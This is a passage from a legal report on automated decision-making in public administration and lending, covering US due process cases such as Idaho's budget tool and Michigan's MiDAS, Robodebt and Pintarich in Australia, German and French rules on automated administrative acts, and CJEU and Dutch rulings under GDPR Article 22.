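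Winmill then applied the *Mathews* test to the rest of the appeal process. Managers could raise a budget only to protect a participant's "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the agency had defined. Participants had much to lose, and the undefined standard made mistakes likely. A definition would cost something to write but would also shorten hearings, so due process required one. The state had also banned the assessors' scoring booklet from hearings because its publisher feared that copying would reduce sales. Winmill ruled that participants must be able to use the relevant pages, since a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars and a protective order could limit the harm to the publisher. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and he ordered the state to plan how every participant would get a competent helper for an appeal.

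The judge held that the budget tool itself was so unreliable that it violated due process. He did not order the state to return to setting budgets by hand, but urged the two sides to agree on a better tool and a schedule for testing it, adding that he was "not requiring perfection".

That better tool still does not exist. After the two sides settled, the state chose a new assessment from another publisher, which refused to let participants see the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reported that a magistrate judge ruled in 2023 that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Judge Winmill found the state in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential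 Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the agency as going "back to square one".

Meanwhile, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This interim protection has probably mattered more to them than any ruling about the software.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing so that elderly and disabled people can stay in their homes. Until 2016, nurses used their professional judgement to decide how much help each person needed. The state then switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, and almost half of the programme's beneficiaries had their services reduced. The plaintiffs in a state lawsuit alleged that their hours of care were cut by an average of 43%, according to the summary in Justia's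 *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

*ARChoices*, a slide deck by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, reports that senior officials testified they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. In a federal trial, the department's software and the method's founder had produced different results for the same client.

A state legislator cited figures showing that only nine of the 281 people who filed individual appeals over two years had won, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A disability lawyer told the paper that people could win only by showing that their notice was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded something wrongly. An appeal could therefore correct the information used in the formula but could not challenge the formula itself.

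An argument about public consultation temporarily stopped the state from using the algorithm. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that the Arkansas Department of Human Services' notice of its new rule had not explained the nature and significance of the change. According to the department's website, he barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. The department responded with an emergency rule, which needed no public notice. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order by five votes to two.

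The department then took public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule. Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018, allowing the department to use the same algorithm again. By then, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment.

The plaintiffs' lawyers had wanted nurses to decide the allocation of hours again, but a federal Medicaid official wrote that Arkansas could not let nurses use discretion in doing so, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool", so in this case federal pressure favoured automation.

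In January 2019 the state replaced the algorithm with another. Nurses from a private company, Optum, now visit people and ask set questions, and software uses the answers to sort people into tiers. Three people sued after losing care for two to three months while their appeals were pending, although Medicaid rules required the state to keep providing it. The department said the loss of care was a mistake. The plaintiffs alleged that the department's computers were programmed to make each cut no later than ten days after the notice.

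The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit let their case proceed, and the state settled in 2023. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) gives the terms: $120,000 for each plaintiff, $100,000 towards legal costs, revised notices and a longer period to appeal. The settlement left the algorithm in place, but benefits would continue automatically during a timely appeal unless the person opted out. Previously, people had to ask for their benefits to continue.

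### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district judged teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher contributed to pupils' progress in standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, and their union sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith allowed the union's due process claim to go to trial. The union's expert could not reproduce the teachers' evaluation scores, and the district did not check them itself. The district also conceded that it could not simply correct one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change the scores of others. Smith accepted that SAS, the company that calculated the scores, was entitled to its trade secrets, but said that a public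 employer could not base dismissals on a secret calculation that teachers could not check.

Smith rejected the union's separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The district, which had already let its contract with SAS lapse, then settled. It agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them, and it paid $237,000 in legal fees.

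### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment system described earlier, looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for the first month and then claimed benefits could appear to be hiding income. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar error. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state collected it by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages.

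The 93% error rate comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 findings that the software had made alone. After the agency reviewed all of the roughly 40,000 such findings, the rate was 85%. It also found errors in 44% of about 22,600 cases in which an employee had played some part. The error rate was much lower in these cases, though they may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still very high for accusations of fraud.

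In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss due process claims against agency officials. Public officials are usually immune from damages unless they violate a clearly established right, but the court held that the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property was clearly established. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state under its own constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million. The agency had begun requiring staff to review automated fraud findings in 2015, but many people had lost money by then.

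### Risk scores at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could see his scores and check his answers, but the company would not disclose how it weighted the answers. He argued that this denied him a sentence based on accurate information and on his individual case.

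In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered the defendant's COMPAS risk scores. The court held that a judge could consider the scores because they were not the "determinative factor" in the sentence. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that studies have raised concerns about racial bias. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Wisconsin courts continued to use COMPAS.

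*Loomis* is the only one of these rulings that expressly reserves the decision for a person, but it also changed the least. A judge can easily state that a score was not decisive, and the court assumed that judges would heed the warnings, an assumption that researchers have tested in experiments on automated advice. The plaintiffs in the other cases had more to challenge: a formula nobody would disclose, data full of errors, or a benefit cut that took effect before the hearing. An agency can fix all of these problems without giving up its software.

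### Opaque software and opaque officials

Bell sees a more fundamental conflict between software and administrative law. He argues that agencies must judge people individually by criteria they have announced, their rules must be rationally connected to their purpose, and outsiders must be able to review their decisions. A learned model can fail each of these requirements because it finds correlations that its own designers may be unable to explain.

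The requirement of announced criteria matters most in individual cases. In *Allentown Mack v. NLRB* (1998), the Supreme Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. Bell argues that a learned model routinely does this because it derives its own standard from past data and consistently applies that hidden standard. He also distinguishes predictions from findings about the past. A model may be good at estimating whether an applicant could find work, but a correlation can't establish what a manager said to an employee on a particular day.

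Publishing the correlations a model has found may not help. Bell imagines a model that links truck accidents to drivers' credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. If an agency refused licences on those grounds, he expects a court would demand an intuitive or causal explanation and, without one, strike the rule down as arbitrary. Public consultation would also lose much of its purpose, since commenters would have to work out themselves why the correlation existed or prove it was a coincidence.

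Coglianese and Lai reply that a human mind can also be a black box, and that the law has never demanded a complete explanation from officials. They think an agency can probably satisfy its duty to give reasons by describing in general terms how it designed the algorithm and what data it used, because courts already defer to agencies on complex technical analysis. They also expect automated decisions to pass the *Mathews* test "quite easily" if they reduce errors and cost less, and suggest that due process might eventually require the use of algorithms.

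The Arkansas case gives their reply some support. The nurses who used to set care hours had no published formula either, and two nurses might well have set different hours. A return to professional judgement would not necessarily have made the decisions easier to predict or challenge.

But under the *Mathews* test, courts consider whether a further safeguard would be worth the burden, as well as the average number of mistakes, so a more accurate system might still need one. Idaho argued that the average participant spent less than their budget, and Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", because hundreds of people still had too little. None of them could have learned from a general description of the data why their own budget had fallen. A human assessor can at least answer questions about a particular case at a hearing, even if the answer is incomplete or self-serving.

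So far, courts have mostly heard easier cases than the ones that worry Bell. Idaho's tool was a list of dollar amounts in a spreadsheet, which the state could have printed on the notice. The secrecy came from the state's choices and from publishers' commercial interests, and judges could address it by ordering disclosure. Disclosing the millions of numbers inside a learned model would not give a claimant the reasons for a decision. A court that applied the same principles to such a model would have to decide whether a rough explanation was enough or the agency had to use a simpler method.

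### What federal agencies must do before anyone sues

Lawsuits usually come after people have lost money or care. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 to try to prevent such harm in federal agencies. The memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that have legal or other significant effects on matters such as people's civil rights, safety, or access to jobs and government services. It does not cover national security systems or state agencies, such as those in Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan.

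Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memo replaced a stricter one from the Biden administration, which had also told agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and, in many cases, to let them opt out in favour of a human. Dropping the notice requirement was significant because notice was central to many of the lawsuits, although the constitutional duty to give notice remains.

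Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using any high-impact system that fell short. However, each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a system by finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them. Agencies also decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact, so one that regards its software as a minor input may conclude that the safeguards don't apply. Agencies therefore largely certified their own compliance by the deadline. The memo gives members of the public no right to sue, and a later administration can easily replace it, as this one did with the previous memo.

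### State rules for private companies

Because due process does not apply to private companies, states have begun to regulate them, and California's rules are among the most specific. Since January 2025, a California statute has prohibited health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional must make that decision. California's privacy agency has also made rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to meet the requirements for such technology. Businesses must tell people in advance that they use it, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let people opt out, though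 in some cases businesses can offer an appeal to a human instead. These requirements do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This exemption is close to this report's definition of meaningful human involvement, and it gives companies a reason either to provide real review or to claim that they do.

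## German, French and Australian law on computers exercising official discretion

Lawmakers and judges in Germany, France and Australia have addressed more directly than American courts whether a computer may exercise an official's discretion. The answer depends mainly on the kind of decision in Germany and on the kind of algorithm in France. The leading Australian case is about whether anyone made a decision.

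### Germany: automation only where the law leaves no choice

A German agency issues an administrative act when it grants a permit, demands a fee or refuses a benefit. Ludwigs and Velling trace how German law gradually came to allow electronic administrative acts and then, on January 1, 2017, acts issued without human involvement. A law to modernise tax procedure introduced the new rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act. According to the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an online edition of the Act, a decision may be fully automated only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

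Discretion here means the official's choice of what to do once the facts are clear. If a statute says that an authority "may" close a restaurant with a dirty kitchen, the official can close it, order a clean-up or give a warning. A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether the facts meet the statutory test. It exists where courts largely accept an official's evaluation because they can't repeat it, as with the grade for an oral exam. Section 35a rules out full automation of any decision that involves either, however accurate the software is.

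Section 35a allows some decisions that require judgement to be automated. German statutes contain many vague terms, such as the requirement that a trader be "reliable", which courts interpret for themselves without deferring to the agency. An official applying such a term uses judgement but has no margin of assessment in the legal sense, so the decision can be automated if another law permits it.

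That other law can be very specific. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows regional public broadcasters to issue fee notices automatically, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. Households pay a flat fee, so most notices require little more than an address and a payment record.

Tax and social benefits have their own procedural codes, with a looser test. A tax office may assess a person's tax entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing an explanation in the tax return field provided for this. The social code applies the same test to benefits. Neither provision mentions discretion, so much depends on who or what decides which cases need an official, as with the US rule on unemployment claims. The tax code partly addresses this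 by requiring tax offices that use risk filters to also send officials a random sample of cases.

German law also tries to protect people with unusual circumstances. Under the federal Act, an agency that automates its decisions must consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated process would have missed. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a German state parliament, copied section 35a and added the same duty.

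Someone who receives an unlawful automated decision can ask an administrative court to annul it but is bound by it until then, and usually has only a short time to object. Agencies can't waive section 35a, but the federal parliament can, because the section is part of an ordinary statute that gives way to more specific federal laws. EU law allows this, since Article 22 of the GDPR exempts automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

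### France: conditions on the algorithm

The French parliament used the same exception in 2018. Its bill let agencies base decisions about individuals solely on an algorithm, even when those decisions involved discretion. Before the bill became law, a group of senators referred it to the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes against the constitution.

The senators argued that an agency that relied on an algorithm alone would give up its power to assess individual situations. They were especially concerned about self-learning algorithms, because if a system can revise its own rules, the agency can't know which rules produced a decision and nobody can publish them in advance. They concluded that the government would be handing software its constitutional power to make regulations, an argument much like the one in American nondelegation challenges.

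In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the French Conseil constitutionnel rejected the claim that the government had given away rule-making power by letting an agency use an algorithm to make decisions. It reasoned that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the agency had set beforehand, and that the agency remained bound by existing law.

The Council also relied on three conditions for using an algorithm as the sole basis of a decision:

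- The agency must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and, if the person asks, disclose the algorithm's main characteristics. If it can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing certain protected secrets, such as those of national defence, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever decides the appeal can't rely solely on the algorithm either. A court that later hears the case can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
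- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, including data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

The "controller", the body responsible for the data processing, must also understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it handled their case. Parliament had spelled out the purpose of this duty through *Amendement n° CL237*, by the bill's rapporteur, Forteza (2018). The Council concluded from this duty that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval cannot be the sole basis of a decision. The agency may no longer be able to explain what such an algorithm did.

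A learned model can pass this part of the test if it does not revise its own rules. For example, an agency could train a model on past applications for housing aid, test it and then use it unchanged for a year. A version that adjusted itself every night to that day's cases would fail unless someone at the agency checked and approved the changes.

The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle for the unchanged model, because even full disclosure of its contents would not explain why a particular applicant was refused. The Council also assumed that the agency had defined the rules and criteria in advance, which fits hand-written rules well but hardly fits a model that derived its criteria from past decisions.

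The Council held that the safeguards in this statute were adequate together, but did not hold that the constitution required every one of them, so the ruling is weaker than a constitutional ban. If Parliament later removed a safeguard and somebody challenged the change, the Council would have to decide whether the rest were enough.

### Australia: a letter without a decision

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer who had filed several returns late, owed A$1,156,787.72 in November 2014, including about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the Tax Office to cancel the interest, which it had discretion to do. After speaking to both men, an official in Hobart typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced and sent a letter that the official never read. In it, the Tax Office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated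 interest, by the end of January. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

The Tax Office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest. He sued, arguing that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again. The official testified that he had not decided anything about the interest and had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

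Australian Public Law's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the trial judge thought the letter did not even purport to record a decision on the interest. On appeal, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter read as an offer to settle the whole debt, but he lost by two votes to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it, and no one had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare.

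Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the idea of a decision as a product of human thought might soon be "an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practice, and whether the outside world would understand the result as a decision. On that test the letter was a decision, as it would have been if a typist had made a mistake in the official's dictation and the official had signed the letter without checking it. Kerr warned that an agency could otherwise disown a letter by pointing to what its official had privately thought. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare.

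The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). Kerr seems to have had the stronger argument about fairness. The majority's test protected the agency that had automated its letters and disadvantaged the person who had relied on the output, even though requiring a human mind looks like a limit on automation.

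### Statutes that treat the output as an official's decision

Parliament can avoid this problem with a deeming provision, a clause that treats a program's output as the official's own decision. Kerr's example was section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011. A similar clause in Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the head's own.

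A person who receives a decision under such a clause can rely on it or challenge it as if an official had written it, without having to show that anyone thought about it. But the official becomes responsible for a conclusion they may know nothing about, and the clause in social security law has no exception for discretion. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, an official advisory body, recommended that computers generally decide alone only where there was no discretion to exercise. Its advice did not bind Parliament, so Australia has no general equivalent of section 35a.

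A deeming provision also can't make an unlawful decision lawful. The software can lawfully do only what the official could have done, as Robodebt showed on a very large scale.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the amount determined their benefit for that fortnight. The scheme's software took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from years before. If they did not reply or had no evidence, it could use the average to calculate a debt.

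This works for someone who earns the same amount all year but fails for people who move in and out of work, as many benefit recipients do. Suppose, with simplified rates, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works for the other 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

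| | Using her actual income | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit she received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging moves half of her wages into months when she had none.

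The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. According to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024), the scheme did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. Before it began, government lawyers had warned that the law probably did not allow averaging income. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals found individual debts invalid. The government did not appeal, which kept the issue out of the courts, and it continued to use the method. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a former student, Deanna Amato.

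The government settled a Robodebt class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. Litigation continued for years, and in September 2026 Parliament passed a bill on payments from another settlement, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Commission found that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in Mortgage Business, and its report described a young man's suicide. It considered removing people from the process a key cause of the harm, according to IDM's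 *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It also warned that more sophisticated AI could have "even more disastrous effects", Information Age reported.

A rule against automated discretion might not have stopped Robodebt, because dividing a number by 26 requires no judgement by an official. The scheme failed because its designers programmed a rule that differed from the one in the statute. The German requirement of specific legal permission might have helped more, since the government would have had to defend the method to Parliament before using it.

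### Reform since the Royal Commission

The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. However, it undertook only to consider acting on these two, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The framework was still a plan nearly three years later, in July 2026, when the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead its development (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

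Parliament has continued to reform benefit programmes. According to Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, it passed a disability insurance bill in August 2026 while the government denied claims about automation and the role of the data company Palantir.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own framework on September 7, 2026. She notes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the framework the Commission wanted still does not exist. Her bill would prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also require risk assessments, explanations, a public register and, for high-risk systems, a way for people to override the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal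 agencies, would audit them. Bills like this rarely pass without government support.

The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that a smaller change, new transparency duties under the Privacy Act, has a fixed start date of December 10, 2026. Organisations will have to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. Robodebt's targets could have learned from such a policy that a computer was involved, but not that its arithmetic was wrong.

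Giving people more rights to complain will also require more people to hear complaints. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

### Rewriting discretion, and signing what the system proposes

In Germany, an agency can't let software make discretionary decisions, even if it shows that the software makes fewer mistakes than its staff. But a legislature can replace the discretion with a fixed rule. Suppose a statute says that an office "may" cancel a debt in cases of hardship. Parliament could instead require the office to cancel the debt of anyone who earns less than €1,200 a month. The new rule involves no discretion, so software could apply it if the law permitted automation. People would know in advance whether they qualified, but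 a man who earned €1,210 and was paying for a sick child's care would get nothing unless Parliament had written an exception for cases like his.

Such a change is not necessarily an evasion. An elected body has made the choice in public, which is better than leaving it to a programmer, and some kinds of discretion produce arbitrary results. The case for removing discretion is weaker when an agency tries to do it through its own guidelines, because German law still expects officials to depart from them in unusual cases.

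An agency can also have a person approve the automated result, which requires no change in the law. Section 35a covers only fully automated acts, and the strictest French conditions apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis of the decision. Even the test in *Pintarich* is easy to meet. If the official in Hobart had read the letter and thought it looked right, he would probably have made a valid decision in under a minute.

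Older doctrines offer some protection. German courts can annul a decision if the official had discretion and failed to use it. Australian courts can set aside a discretionary decision that an official made by applying a policy without regard to the merits of the case. They can also set aside one made at the direction of "another person", but that wording fits software poorly. Under each doctrine, the claimant has to show how little thought the official gave to a decision issued in the official's name.

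The French authorities have recognised this problem but not solved it. According to a written answer in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, human intervention must be real and not only formal, but the law it describes relies on transparency. A report on Vie publique, a government information site, notes that court rulings and research still raise doubts about how much people contribute to decisions that agencies call "partially automated". Australian parliamentarians have at least adopted a definition that includes such decisions. In *Automated decision-making*, a parliamentary committee chapter, the term covers systems that recommend an outcome or help find the facts, as well as those that decide alone.

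The French duty to give notice is similarly broad. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, it applies even when an algorithm was only part of the basis for a decision. A claimant can therefore learn that software was involved and ask how it works, but the notice does not show whether the official who signed the decision considered anything else.

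## Article 22 of the GDPR on solely automated decisions

The German and French rules on official decisions are subject to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 22 has applied since May 2018 and binds companies as well as public bodies. A French law of 1978 had already stopped courts from judging a person's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile, and an EU directive of 1995 contained a forerunner of Article 22. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023.

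### What triggers Article 22

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) identified three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, a computer must have made it alone, and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly".

The GDPR does not define a decision, and the court read the word broadly. It relied partly on a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) that gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, as when an authority cancels a benefit. Other effects count if they are about as serious. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give effects on access to credit, health care, jobs and education as examples, and treat the effects of most targeted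 advertising as too minor.

The word "solely" is the hardest part of Article 22 to interpret. Read literally, it would let a company avoid the article by having an employee click a button to approve each decision, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much a person must contribute.

### Three exceptions

An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The CJEU held that these safeguards must include the same three rights, sound statistical methods, and measures against error and discrimination. The organisation may not base the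 decision on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

The person affected can therefore lift the restriction by consenting, and a legislature can lift it by passing a law. Consent has to be free, which is doubtful when an employer or a benefits office asks for it. Germany and France used the exception for national law to allow some automated official decisions. The court also held that a national law can't authorise profiling (the use of personal data to evaluate someone) that breaches the GDPR's basic principles, or fix the result in advance where the GDPR requires interests to be balanced case by case.

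People can complain to their data protection authority, go to court and claim damages. The authority can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether people have to invoke this right or the article is a prohibition. Under the first reading, a bank may automate its refusals until a customer objects, while a prohibition means it needs an exception before it starts. The difference matters because many people never learn that software decided their case.

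Those who argued that Article 22 applies only when a person invokes it pointed to the word "right" and to the article's place in a chapter of rights that people have to exercise, such as the right to see their data. But the exception for explicit consent would then make little sense, since anyone who stayed silent would already have allowed the decision. The 2018 guidelines adopted the stricter reading, and the CJEU agreed, calling Article 22 "a prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it. The court addressed the point in only one short paragraph, without discussing the opposing arguments, but regulators can now rely on the ruling to act without waiting for a complaint.

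### The test of human involvement, and the Uber and Ola rulings

Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a computer-generated profile without any real influence on the result, Article 22 still applies.

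The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind in April 2023, in a case brought by Uber drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, reports that Uber told four drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described the alleged fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply because its software only raised suspicions and a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

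According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the appeal judges found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". They also had no examples or figures for what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. Uber also invoked trade secrets, but according to Eurofound (2023), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, the court did not accept them as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

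American constitutional law required much less in the telephone subsidy case, where an agency's formal approval of a private company's figures was enough. In the Amsterdam case, the company had to produce evidence that its reviewers had actually reviewed the decisions. Which side must produce this evidence can decide the case, because the company has it and the driver doesn't.

The same court ruled on two related disputes that day, both described by WageIndicator. In one, Uber drivers wanted to know how the company matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their ratings. In the other, drivers for Ola, a rival company, asked about its system for allocating journeys, its "earning profile" of each driver and its "fraud probability score". The court treated many of these processes as automated decisions, including the allocation of rides, which a company might describe as ordinary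 logistics.

Uber did not immediately give the drivers their information after they won. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that an Amsterdam court ordered Uber in October 2023 to pay dismissed drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

In the Uber case, one company ran the software and dismissed the drivers. In lending, one company often calculates a score and another uses it. The CJEU ruled on this arrangement in 2023, in a case usually called SCHUFA after Germany's main credit agency.

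A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court.

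The German judges saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would have to explain it but couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as a decision in its own right. Its reasoning depended on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score already affects the person significantly, and the calculation is fully automated. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it. The CJEU returned the case to the German court, which had serious doubts that Germany's scoring statute was a valid authorisation.

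This reasoning applies the legal question to the agency's computer instead of the bank's employee. Software that officially only makes recommendations can fall under Article 22 if the people who receive them nearly always follow them. This makes it much harder to evade the rule by having a person sign off on the software's output.

It also makes the law harder to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal commentary, points out that the status of the score depends on a factual finding about how lenders use it. The same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. A credit agency can't easily see how its customers use the score, and it has a reason to believe them when they say it is only one factor. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers had told it this.

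### One loan application, four designs

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000. A credit agency gives her a score of 54 out of 100, and the bank normally requires 60. The bank could organise its decision in at least four ways.

| Design | What happens to applicants below 60 | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Software refuses them all, and nobody looks | Yes, to the refusal and to the score |
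| Signature | An employee sees only the score and confirms each refusal | Almost certainly, to both |
| Hurried review | An employee sees the whole file and may override the score, but has six minutes per case and overrides 3 in 100 | Uncertain |
| Real review | A loan officer checks payslips, talks to the applicant if something is unclear, and approves about 25 in 100 | Probably not |

The bank's refusal in the first design is an example the GDPR gives of a solely automated decision. The agency's score also counts as one because it determines the outcome. If an employee signs the refusal after a token review, the refusal is still solely automated, and the score still counts because the bank draws strongly on it.

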